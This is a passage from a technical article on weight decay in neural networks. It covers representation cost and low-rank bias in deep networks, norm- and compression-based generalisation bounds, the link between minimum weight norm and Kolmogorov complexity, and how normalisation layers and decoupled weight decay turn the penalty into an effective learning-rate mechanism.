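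At depth 2, the cost is the sum of the singular values, or nuclear norm. At greater depths, it is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm, which is not a true norm because it violates the triangle inequality. As L grows, the term for each nonzero singular value tends to 1, so the cost tends to the rank of J. The table compares a matrix with singular values 2 and 0 to one with singular values 1 and 1.

| Depth L | Singular values 2 and 0 | Singular values 1 and 1 |
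|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 2 |

Weight decay on a single matrix favours spreading the stretching over both directions rather than concentrating it in one. With two layers the penalties are equal, and with more layers weight decay favours the matrix of lower rank. The formula for the penalty is the same for any number of layers, so the preference for low rank comes from multiplying the matrices together.

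### Deep ReLU networks

Ongie and Parhi extended this theory to ReLU networks of any depth. Two rules describe how the cost behaves:

C_L(αf) = |α|^(2/L)·C_L(f)

C_L(f + g) ≤ C_L(f) + C_L(g)

Multiplying the weights in each of a network's L layers by |α|^(1/L), and adjusting the biases, scales its output by |α|. Running two networks side by side and adding their outputs computes the sum of their functions. At depth 10, doubling a function raises the sum of squared weights by only 15%, whereas adding an unrelated function can raise it much more.

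A deep network can also rescale its input with only a modest increase in the sum of squared weights. A hat of half-width 0.01 is the wide hat with its input multiplied by 100. In a two-layer network, the narrow hat needs a sum of squares 100 times as large as the wide hat does, but at depth 10 the factor is only 100^(2/10), or about 2.5.

With more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, the set of functions with cost at most 1 is not convex. For example, the functions (ReLU(x₁), 0) and (0, ReLU(x₂)) each have cost 1. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the average of these functions multiplies each input by ½, so its local slope matrix has two singular values of ½. Ongie and Parhi proved that the product of the two largest singular values of a function's local slope matrix is at most (C_L/2)ᴸ. The average therefore has a cost of at least 2·(¼)^(1/L), which is 1.26 at depth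 3 and more than 1 at every greater depth.

This bears on whether weight decay is equivalent to a constraint. In the three-weight example, squaring the penalty closed the gap between the two. But raising the penalty to a power changes only the radius of each ball, not its shape, so it can't make a non-convex ball convex. For deep networks with several outputs, we therefore can't use convexity to show that weight decay and a constraint are equivalent, even when we work with functions instead of weights. This doesn't prove that a gap appears for any particular dataset.

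Ongie and Parhi also proved that the penalised problem always has a best function, and that hidden layers of width n², where n is the number of training examples, are enough to compute one. With 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion units per layer, so the result is of little use for networks of realistic width.

A function with finite cost at one depth has finite cost at every greater depth, and the pyramid shows that more functions have finite cost at depth 3 than at depth 2. Nobody knows whether each further layer gives more functions finite cost, or whether at some depth every function with bounded slopes has finite cost. It is also unknown whether the cost for deep networks is within a constant factor of a true norm.

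The smallest sum of squared weights that computes a function, divided by depth, is only partly understood in the limit of great depth. Ongie and Parhi proved that this limit is at least the Jacobian rank, the largest number of independent directions in which the output can change near a typical point. For piecewise linear functions that finite networks compute, Jacot proved that the limit is at most the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values from which a network could compute the output. Jacot conjectures that the limit equals the bottleneck rank, which would extend the bias toward low rank from linear networks to nonlinear ones.

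### Oscillations that only depth makes cheap

The choice of norm also decides what depth can do. The tent function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row gives a zigzag with 512 peaks and slopes of ±1,024. A two-layer network needs a sum of squared weights of about 4.2 million to compute the zigzag on this interval. A network with ten hidden layers of two units each needs at most 382, and the sum grows by only 40 with each further layer, although each one doubles the number of peaks.

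This advantage disappears under the path norm. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) build function classes one layer at a time. Each class contains the combinations of ReLU units applied to functions from the previous class, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The resulting measure is a true norm, and for ReLU networks it equals the path norm. They prove that, for functions of one input, extra layers enlarge the class by at most a constant factor that does not depend on depth. Functions of bounded norm therefore can't oscillate rapidly along any direction, however many inputs they have.

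The ten-tent network has a path norm of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, since each tent multiplies the total by 2 + 4. Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that deep networks can produce high frequencies because amplification compounds across layers, not because of repeated use of the ReLU alone. Weight decay penalises the sum of squares, so it adds only a small penalty for this amplification. We could say that small weights mean few sharp bends in a two-layer network with one input, but the same limit on the weights allows deeper networks to compute functions that bend hundreds of times.

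### A case where the norm grows and the rank falls

If deep networks favour low rank, rank may be a better measure of simplicity than norms. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, tested this idea on matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries. The observed entries serve as training data and the missing ones as test data. Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured that gradient descent on a two-layer linear network, started near zero and without a penalty, finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues had conjectured that no norm describes the completion it finds.

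Razin and Cohen's example is a matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the missing entry. Its determinant is −1 for every x, so the product of its two singular values is always 1. Both are 1 at x = 0, and they are about 10.1 and 0.1 at x = 10. Razin and Cohen use the effective rank, a continuous version of rank that is 2 when the two singular values are equal and approaches 1 as one of them dominates. It falls from 2 at x = 0 to about 1.06 at x = 10. The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest at x = 0, where the effective rank is highest.

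They then followed gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a linear network of two or more layers whose initial weights are balanced. The determinant of the product matrix can't change sign during this process. If it starts positive, then

x·w₂₂ > w₁₂·w₂₁

throughout training, where w₂₂, w₁₂ and w₂₁ are the network's current values for the observed entries. Fitting the data brings the right-hand side close to 1 and w₂₂ close to 0, which forces x towards infinity. Every norm of the matrix then grows without limit while its effective rank falls towards 1. For common random starting points, the determinant is positive with probability ½.

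This settles the dispute in favour of Arora and colleagues, at least for these networks. The extreme behaviour depends on an observed entry being exactly zero. If that entry is small but nonzero, the norm may end up large but finite. Razin and Cohen suggest that minimising rank is a more useful description. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) develops this idea further. In experiments, Razin and Cohen also found a similar preference for low rank in tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a certain kind of nonlinear network.

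The theorem concerns training with λ = 0, and weight decay has the opposite effect in this example. Because the singular values are σ and 1/σ, the penalty on an exact fit is σ^(2/L) + σ^(−2/L), which is smallest at σ = 1 for every depth L. The global minimum under a vanishing penalty therefore has x = 0 and the highest effective rank. So norms do not describe the implicit regularisation of gradient descent here, but they correctly describe the effect of explicit weight decay. The example also shows that a penalty that tends to the rank as depth grows need not select the matrix closest to low rank.

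### Rank in trained networks

Researchers have since measured whether weight decay lowers rank in practice. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) uses changes in singular values during training to connect regularisation, memorisation and grokking. In grokking, test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data.

Language models allow a fairly direct test of the theory. In a transformer, the attention scores between positions in a text depend on the product of two matrices, W_KᵀW_Q, with no activation function between them. The two matrices form a two-layer linear network, so a squared-norm penalty on them is a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. Kobayashi and colleagues derived this and reported lower ranks in small experiments. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) repeated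 the measurement on larger models, including one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models.

At the usual setting of λ = 0.1, the attention matrices stayed close to the highest rank their shape allows. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of W_KᵀW_Q but barely changed the rank of the other attention product, which determines what information passes between positions, even though the same theory applies to both. In Llama-2 models, the rank of that second product was stable up to λ = 1.0 and collapsed at higher values, along with the models' performance.

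The nuclear-norm argument thus correctly predicts that the rank falls, but not by how much. It may not fully apply to these models because they use AdamW, whose weight decay differs from a squared-norm penalty. Han and colleagues also found that models with stronger weight decay learned new tasks better afterwards, and conjecture that lower rank helps by keeping the model from fitting noise. They varied λ and not the rank itself, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from the other effects of weight decay.

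For nonlinear networks, the evidence is mixed. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports training fully connected networks on SGEMM, a regression dataset, with four values of λ. The layers' weights lined up with the features they received only at the largest value, 0.001, and the low-rank structure appeared together with this alignment. The noise in the features still shrank at the other three values, 0.0001, 0.00001 and zero.

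*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) found almost the reverse in networks that had learned an algorithm. Keeping only the 50 largest singular values of the change training made to each weight matrix preserved about 88% of the squared Frobenius norm, but the networks then performed no better than chance. Accuracy began to recover only at ranks of 80 to 100. Stronger weight decay left the distribution of singular values about the same but moved the information needed for the task further into the small ones, which made the networks harder to compress.

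## Small weights as a preference instead of a limit

Weight decay sets no hard limit on the weights, so we can also read it as a ranking that puts functions with small weights first. A generalisation bound for a norm ball has to cover the worst function in the ball, while a bound based on a ranking can depend on the rank of the one function that training found.

### The penalty as a Gaussian prior

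Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that one chooses before seeing the data. Suppose the prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The density of a weight vector w is then proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2s²). Suppose also that the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, as cross-entropy is. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probabilities of all n labels. The negative logarithm of the result, divided by n, is

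R̂(w) + ‖w‖²/(2ns²) + a constant

This is the training loss plus the squared-norm penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 1/(ns²). Minimising the penalised loss therefore finds the weights with the highest probability density given the data.

With n = 50,000 and λ = 0.0005, s is 0.2, and a weight norm of 50 adds 0.625 to the loss. A network with all weights at zero gives ten classes equal probability and has a loss of 2.30, so a network of norm 50 ranks above it if its training loss is below about 1.68.

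In ridge regression, a given λ corresponded to a ball whose radius depended on the labels. The prior does not have this problem, because s depends only on n and λ. But if λ is fixed, the prior still changes with the size of the training set, and quadrupling that size halves s.

The correspondence between weight decay and a prior on the weights breaks down for decoupled weight decay, the kind AdamW uses, as Musat (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. Also, the prior's density is highest at zero, but typical draws are far from zero. With a million weights, each with standard deviation s = 0.2, nearly every draw has a norm close to 200, because there are so many more weight vectors at that distance than near zero.

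### Ranking functions without excluding any

Structural risk minimisation gave each ball of weights its own share of the failure probability δ. We can go further and give each function its own share. Take a countable set of functions and a prior P(f) whose values add up to at most 1. If the bound for f may fail with probability δP(f), the union bound shows that all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For a loss between 0 and 1,

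R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((log(1/P(f)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

The set may include enough functions to fit any labelling of the data. Its Rademacher complexity would then be as large as possible, but that does not affect the bound for a function with a high prior probability.

A strong preference can still act much like a restriction. If the prior is spread equally over N functions, log(1/P(f)) is log N, the usual term for a class of that size. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that if nearly all of the prior is spread evenly over a small subset, the bound for functions in that subset approaches the bound for a class containing only those functions. Unlike a restriction, the preference leaves functions outside the subset available, but with a looser bound.

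Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that deep learning in general is best understood in terms of preferences instead of limits. Wilson calls a preference that rules nothing out a soft inductive bias, and recommends combining a very flexible model with a soft bias towards simple solutions. One example is a high-degree polynomial with the penalty Σⱼ cʲwⱼ², where c > 1, which penalises the coefficients of higher powers of x more heavily. On three regression problems of varying complexity, Wilson compared a polynomial of degree 2, an unpenalised one of degree 15 and one of degree 15 with this penalty. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every training set size.

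Architectures can have soft biases too. A convolutional network has translation symmetry built in, so shifting the image shifts its features. Residual pathway priors, which Finzi and colleagues proposed in 2021, only encourage a chosen symmetry. According to Wilson, models with these priors often matched exactly symmetric models on data with that symmetry, and did much better when the symmetry was approximate or absent.

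This is good evidence for preferences, but weaker evidence for weight decay. Plain weight decay penalises every coefficient of a polynomial equally. Bishop, whose textbook is the source of the ten noisy points, uses the corresponding prior and finds that a polynomial of intermediate degree is the most likely to have generated the data. Wilson calls that result an artefact of a bad prior and argues that if the penalty were larger for higher-degree terms, the preferred polynomial could have an arbitrarily high degree. So whether a squared-norm penalty is a useful preference depends on what the weights do in the model.

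### The norm relative to the noise

The bound for countable sets does not apply directly to real-valued weights, because any single weight vector has prior probability zero. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, solve this by replacing the trained network with a distribution Q over networks. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the following version. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

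E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R̂] + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q/P) over draws from Q. The prior P has to be independent of the training data, but Q can depend on them.

Let P be a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation σ in every direction, and let Q be the same Gaussian centred at the trained weights w. (In this section σ is the width of the noise, not a random sign.) A draw from Q is w + u, where u is the noise, and

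log(Q/P) = (‖w + u‖² − ‖u‖²)/(2σ²) = (‖w‖² + 2w·u)/(2σ²)

The term w·u averages to zero, so

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²)

This bound contains the quantity that weight decay penalises and has no product over layers. The table gives the size of the square-root term for n = 50,000, δ = 0.01 and ‖w‖ = 50.

| σ | KL | Square-root term | Norm of the noise in a million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12,500,000 | 11.2 | 10 |
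| 0.1 | 125,000 | 1.12 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,250 | 0.11 | 1,000 |

The same network gets a vacuous bound at σ = 0.1 and a useful one at σ = 1, provided that it still predicts well with that much noise added to its weights. Both errors in the bound are averages over noisy networks, so noise that ruins the predictions raises the training error and makes the bound useless. Doubling both the weights and σ leaves the KL term unchanged, so the norm matters only relative to the amount of noise that the weights can tolerate.

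This condition is demanding because in a network with a million weights and a norm of 50, a typical weight is 0.05, so noise with σ = 1 is 20 times as large as the weights. If a network with d weights instead tolerates noise as large as a typical weight, σ = ‖w‖/√d, the KL term is d/2, which depends on the number of weights but not on their norm. For a million weights, the square-root term is 2.24.

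Trained networks can be much more sensitive to noise in their weights than that. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to the weights of a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced its accuracy to 67%.

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) derives a spectral-norm bound for the network without noise by calculating how much weight noise is guaranteed to leave the margins nearly intact. For ten 1,000 × 1,000 matrices with spectral norm 1 and X/γ = 1, the formula allows σ ≈ 0.00002. Because the guarantee must cover the worst case, it allows far less noise than real networks can tolerate, which is one reason such bounds are vacuous. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization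 Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) improves on this bound by allowing more noise in directions that affect the output less.

### Bounds below 100%

Dziugaite and Roy, in *Computing nonvacuous generalization bounds for deep (stochastic) neural networks* (2017), computed an informative bound numerically. They adjusted Q, the distribution from which the network's weights are drawn, to make the bound small, rather than fixing Q in advance. For a network with noisy weights on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the bound on test error was about 17%, and the measured test error was about 2.5%.

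Later work also used compression. If a file of C bits can store a network, a suitable prior gives log(1/P(f)) ≤ C·log 2 + 2·log C, which we can put into the bound for countable sets. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a file of one kilobyte gives a complexity term of 0.24, and anything above about 18 kilobytes gives a vacuous bound. A million weights at ordinary 32-bit precision take four megabytes. Lotfi and colleagues, in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), therefore trained only a small set of numbers that determines all the weights, and stored those numbers at low precision.

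Both methods certify an altered network. Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of the original network. They add a bound on the error of a simpler surrogate to a bound on how often the surrogate and the original disagree, which they measure on unlabelled data. The table includes earlier figures that Göring and colleagues collected, such as those from *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021).

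| Source | Data | Network certified | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST | noisy | 2.5% | 17% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | noisy | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | compressed | 1% | 11.6% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | compressed | – | 58.2% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | original, compressed surrogate | 5.8% | 35.1% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | original, noisy surrogate | 5.8% | 28.1% |

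For comparison, a bound based on weight norms for the same CIFAR-10 network came to about 4 × 10²¹ per cent.

Small weights explain little of these low figures, however. For CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained each surrogate on half or more of the training data and used the rest to compute the bound. They then centred the prior on the pretrained weights w₀, so the complexity term depended on ‖w − w₀‖² instead of ‖w‖². The remaining KL term was only about 1.6, and the compressed update took up about 30 bytes. They found that the compression bound was lowest for updates that improved the network little or not at all. Nearly all of the learning had happened during pretraining, which the complexity term did not measure, and the rest of the data served mainly as a test set. Their tightest bound, 17.4%, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the remaining examples.

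Similar methods give bounds for language models. Wilson cites 2024 work by Lotfi and colleagues that gives non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters. This required adapting the theory to an unbounded loss and to dependence between the words of a text. Bazinet and colleagues computed bounds for two smaller language models they had trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. On a loss that can't exceed 0.18, the bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, with test losses of 0.012 and 0.010. The surrogates kept the pretrained weights frozen and added a compressed update of about two kilobytes. These bounds therefore cover learning to classify reviews, but not the earlier learning of language.

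A tight bound does not necessarily explain why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, examined the separate terms of the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The compressed network had a large training error, which grew with the size of the training set until it was close to the test error. The KL term hardly changed with the amount of data, and was about equally flat for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most of the bound therefore came from the error that compression introduced. Zhang and Louis conclude that such a bound arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme rather than what makes the original network generalise. The bounds do show that some networks close to the trained one have short descriptions, but not that weight decay is the reason.

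### Minimum norm and shortest program

Musat proved a direct link between small weights and short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, in some fixed programming language. The network in the theorem is a transformer whose single block runs again and again, with one more position of working memory after each pass. Its weights must be whole multiples of a fixed step q and lie within a fixed range. Such a network can carry out any computation if it has enough time. For functions that turn strings into strings and always produce an answer,

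smallest ‖w‖²/q² ~ K(f)/log₂ K(f)

where the minimum is over all networks of this type that compute f, of any size, and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. A nonzero weight adds at least 1 to ‖w‖²/q², so a network with ‖w‖²/q² = N has at most N nonzero weights. Recording each position takes about log₂ N bits, so a program of about N·log₂ N bits can simulate the network. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores it in the pattern of zeros and q's in a large, mostly empty matrix, which a fixed circuit reads to run the program. A program of a million bits should then need about 50,000 nonzero weights. However, the convergence is slow, and at that length the matrix in the proof has about 375,000 nonzero entries.

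The fixed step q is essential. With real-valued weights, a squared penalty usually favours replacing one large weight with many small ones, as it did in linear models. The grid prevents this because every nonzero weight has magnitude at least q, so bounding the squared norm limits the number of nonzero weights. Ordinary weight decay does not by itself set weights to zero.

Musat also derives a bound on test error that depends on the norm but not on the size of the network. Its main term is √(N·log₂ N / n), where n is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, N has to be below about 4,000 for this term to be less than 1. If q is 0.01, a single weight of 1 contributes 10,000 to N, which is already more than that limit.

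The theorem concerns the smallest possible norm, and Musat stresses that it does not cover training dynamics. Gradient descent may never find the network that the proof constructs. The penalised loss also favours the function with the shortest total description only if λ is matched to the length of that description, which nobody knows in advance.

The result also does not extend easily from the best network to the whole prior. Musat considered increasingly large networks of this type with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, almost no draw has a small norm. If the number stays finite, almost every network drawn never produces output. The theorem therefore shows that a norm can rank functions by simplicity, but not that random or trained weights favour the functions ranked as simpler.

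### The functions that random weights compute

Another approach ignores the norm and asks how often random weights give the right answers. Draw the weights from the prior, and let p be the probability that the resulting classifier gets every training label right. Statisticians call p the marginal likelihood. Now choose at random, according to the prior, among the classifiers that fit. For two classes, Zhang and Louis give a bound on the population error R of the chosen classifier:

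−log(1 − R) < (log(1/p) + log n + 2·log(1/δ)) / (n − 1)

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and, given that set, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of classifier.

Suppose n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. If random weights match the labels no better than coin tosses, p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound on R is just over ½, which is no better than guessing. If p is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, the bound is 9.7%. The prior can therefore give a useful guarantee even when a network drawn from it is extremely unlikely to match all the labels.

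Zhang and Louis found that this bound was close to the actual errors and higher for harder datasets and noisier labels. But weight decay can't explain this result. λ corresponds to the width of the Gaussian prior, and in a ReLU network without biases, p doesn't depend on that width, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change any decision. The preference that this bound measures comes from the architecture.

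The bound also leaves out feature learning. To estimate p, Zhang and Louis used a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide network with random weights, whose features do not adapt to the task. The estimate depends only on the architecture and the data, so it would be the same for two networks trained with different optimisers or values of λ, even if one predicted better. It also concerns a randomly chosen classifier, not the trained network. Zhang and Louis acknowledge these limitations and say that one of the main open questions is why finite networks outperform their Gaussian processes.

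### Measuring the learned features

Some recent bounds measure the features that training produces. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, proved one that gives each trained network its own complexity. In simplified form, the generalisation gap is at most of order

√( (1/n) · Σ (h_in + h_out)·r )

The sum runs over the layers. Each layer has h_in inputs and h_out outputs, and r is the number of directions in which the features entering it vary appreciably. Weight norms still appear in the full formula, but mainly inside logarithms and in the threshold for counting a direction towards r, so they no longer multiply across layers.

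Li and Xu computed the resulting dimension for residual networks on CIFAR-10. From 20 to 110 layers, it fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, while the gap between test and training error fell from 7.5% to 5.8%. The dimension therefore falls with the gap as networks get deeper, whereas the number of weights rises. But the dimension is still larger than the number of weights in each network. Dividing even its smallest value by the 50,000 training examples and taking the square root gives about 7, so the bound is vacuous. Computing the bound from the training data alone also requires assuming that the training features represent the population's features well enough, which Li and Xu leave as an open problem.

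Göring and colleagues obtained much smaller numbers by testing the features directly. They retrained the network with a fifth of the data left out, then classified the omitted examples by their nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. Their bound adds three rates, each with an allowance for sampling: how often the nearest-neighbour label is wrong, how often it differs from the retrained network's label, and how often the retrained network's label differs from the original network's. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Including the allowances, the bound was 12.4%, while the test error was 4.3%.

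This calculation uses no norm or parameter count. It is closer to cross-validation than to a theory of complexity, because its guarantee comes from held-out examples. It also gives a way to locate the source of the error, which here was mostly the arrangement of the classes in the last layer.

Göring and colleagues tested whether that arrangement matters for generalisation by training six-layer networks on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with a penalty that pushed apart the features of examples from the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards chance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the penalty may also have changed other things in the network. The penalty acted on the features, not on the size of the weights, so the experiment does not show whether weight decay helps networks group examples of the same class.

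## What weight decay restricts in networks as they are trained

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the network's signals to a standard size. The results on representation cost are for networks without these layers. A network that has them can compute the same function with very small or very large weights, so limiting the size of the weights may not limit the functions it can compute at all.

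### Scale invariance

For each unit, batch normalisation takes the weighted sum w·x for every example in a batch, subtracts the mean of these sums and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a trainable gain and adds a trainable shift. If the sums for three examples are 2, 4 and 6, their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 1.63, so the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Halving the weights changes the sums to 1, 2 and 3, but it also halves the mean and the standard deviation, so the normalised values stay the same.

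The output therefore depends on the direction of w but not on its length. This scale invariance means that the training error satisfies R̂(cw) = R̂(w) for every c > 0. Layer normalisation takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units in a layer, so it makes only the layer's whole weight matrix scale-invariant. Doubling the weights of a single unit still increases its share of the layer's output.

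For scale-invariant weights, every norm ball of positive radius contains the same functions, because any w outside the ball can be scaled down to fit inside it without changing the function it computes. Limiting the norm therefore leaves the hypothesis class and its Rademacher complexity unchanged. Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that the squared-norm penalty does not favour simpler functions either. The penalised loss has no minimum, because halving w always cuts the penalty to a quarter without affecting the training error. The proof that a penalty gives the same solution as a constraint doesn't apply here, because it starts from a minimiser of the penalised loss.

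Penalising the gains and shifts as well as the weights changes little. In a ReLU network, scaling a layer's gains and shifts scales its output, and the next normalisation layer cancels this scaling. According to van Laarhoven, the penalty regularises only the gains of the last layer.

### How fast the direction turns

Weight decay still affects training, because the length of w determines how far each step turns it. Moving w along its own direction leaves the training error unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Differentiating R̂(cw) = R̂(w) with respect to w also gives

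∇R̂(cw) = ∇R̂(w)/c

so doubling the weights halves the gradient.

Let G be the size of the gradient when w has norm 1. If w is rescaled, the gradient has size G/‖w‖, and a step of gradient descent turns w by an angle of about ηG/‖w‖². The factor η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate, so doubling the weights cuts this rate to a quarter.

Because each step is perpendicular to w, Pythagoras' theorem shows that training without weight decay always lengthens w:

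‖w‖² ← ‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖²

If G stays constant, ‖w‖⁴ grows by about 2η²G² per step. Once this growth outweighs its initial value, the weights turn by about 1/√(2t) radians at step t, whatever the learning rate. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports this slowdown in the first layer of a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate fell by a factor of 10 in the first 50 passes through the data, whereas weight decay kept it roughly constant between scheduled learning-rate changes.

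Weight decay multiplies w by (1 − ηλ) before the gradient step, so the norm now changes as

‖w‖² ← (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖²

It settles where the shrinkage, about 2ηλ‖w‖², equals the growth:

‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

angle per step = ηG/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ)

For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the direction turns by 0.01 radians per step, or a little over half a degree. This angle does not depend on the size of the gradient. Multiplying λ by 16 halves the norm and makes the direction turn four times as fast, so stronger weight decay acts like a higher learning rate.

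Van Laarhoven derived this equilibrium norm and observed it in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, at settings where training had time to reach it. (The paper prints the resulting effective learning rate as √(η/λ), but its formulas give √(ηλ).) Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extended the calculation to other optimisers. With a momentum of 0.9, for example, the angle per step falls from 0.01 to about 0.007, although successive steps then point in more similar directions. Their formulas assume pure-noise gradients, so the equilibrium does not require the loss to have converged. The predicted angles agreed well with those measured in the scale-invariant layers of a ResNet-50 and a modified GPT-2.

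The weights take time to reach equilibrium, and until they do, their initial size still affects how fast their direction changes. The distance of ‖w‖⁴ from its final value shrinks by a fraction of about 4ηλ per step, so with the values above it falls to 37% of its initial value in 5,000 steps, or about 13 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

*An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* (Li and Arora, 2019) shows that this constant turning can prevent training from converging, using a linear classifier on separable data. Training reaches the best solution with either batch normalisation or weight decay, but not with both. Near the correct direction, the gradients are too small to offset the decay, so the norm shrinks. This makes the gradients larger, until one step moves the weights away from that direction. With ηλ = 0.00005, the paper's theorem implies that the error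 repeatedly rises above 0.1%, even with very large batches.

### The same functions without weight decay

Li and Arora also proved that weight decay is unnecessary for scale-invariant weights if the learning rate grows instead. Without momentum, the proof is short. Let ρ = 1 − ηλ, so a step with weight decay is

w_{t+1} = ρw_t − η∇R̂(w_t)

Now define v_t = w_t/ρᵗ. It has the same direction as w_t and therefore computes the same function. Dividing the step by ρ^(t+1) and using ∇R̂(w_t) = ∇R̂(v_t)/ρᵗ gives

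v_{t+1} = v_t − (η/ρ^(2t+1))·∇R̂(v_t)

This is gradient descent without weight decay, with a learning rate that grows by a factor of 1/ρ² per step. The networks in the two runs compute the same function at every step, but the ratio of their weight norms grows exponentially.

With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, the learning rate has to grow by about 0.1% per step. Li and Arora trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 in this way, multiplying the learning rate by 1.481 with each pass through the data. Over 80 passes, such a schedule raises the learning rate by a factor of about 4 × 10¹³ and the norm by a factor of about 7 million. They froze the gains, the shifts and the last layer to make the whole network scale-invariant. In their run, the norm of a convolutional layer grew exponentially, and its square stayed proportional to the learning rate.

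The run with the growing learning rate has no penalty and no limit on its norm, so a smaller hypothesis class can't explain its test error. The run with weight decay has exactly the same test error. For scale-invariant weights, any benefit of weight decay must therefore come from its effect on the effective learning rate. Experiments can test this by matching that rate between runs.

The equivalence is also a problem for complexity measures that depend on the size of the weights. Zhang and Louis proved a version of it in which weight decay varies over time, and used it to increase the norms arbitrarily without changing the learned function. A measure such as the path norm then grows by orders of magnitude while the test error stays the same.

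### Decoupled weight decay

Under Adam, a squared-norm penalty in the loss makes weights with larger gradients decay more slowly, because Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With λ = 0.0001 and learning rate η, the penalty shrinks a weight of 1 by about 0.001η per step if its gradients are typically 0.1, and by about 0.1η if they are typically 0.001.

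Loshchilov and Hutter introduced decoupled weight decay to avoid this. If u is the update that the optimiser computes from the loss alone, the step is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

Both weights in the example now shrink by 0.0001η. With Adam's update as u, this is AdamW as implemented in the software library PyTorch. Loshchilov and Hutter's original version instead multiplies each weight by 1 − λ, regardless of the base learning rate. Rescaling λ makes the two versions equivalent, but they behave differently if η changes and λ stays the same.

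Decoupling also changes the equilibrium. AdamW's updates have about the same length however large the gradient is, so a typical weight in a scale-invariant layer settles at a size of about √(η/(2λ)). All these layers then turn at the same speed, proportional to √(ηλ). If the penalty is added to Adam's loss instead, the speed depends on each layer's gradients. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi found that all layers turned at similar speeds under AdamW, while under Adam with the penalty the speeds differed by a factor of about 30. AdamW's accuracy was about half a percentage point higher, and forcing the layers to turn at equal speeds under Adam roughly closed the gap. This suggests that decoupling helps by balancing the speed of learning across layers, rather than by penalising large weights more consistently.

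### Constraints of radius 1/λ

Decoupled weight decay can also act as a constraint, in a norm that depends on the optimiser. Suppose the update u never has a norm above 1. By the triangle inequality, one step gives

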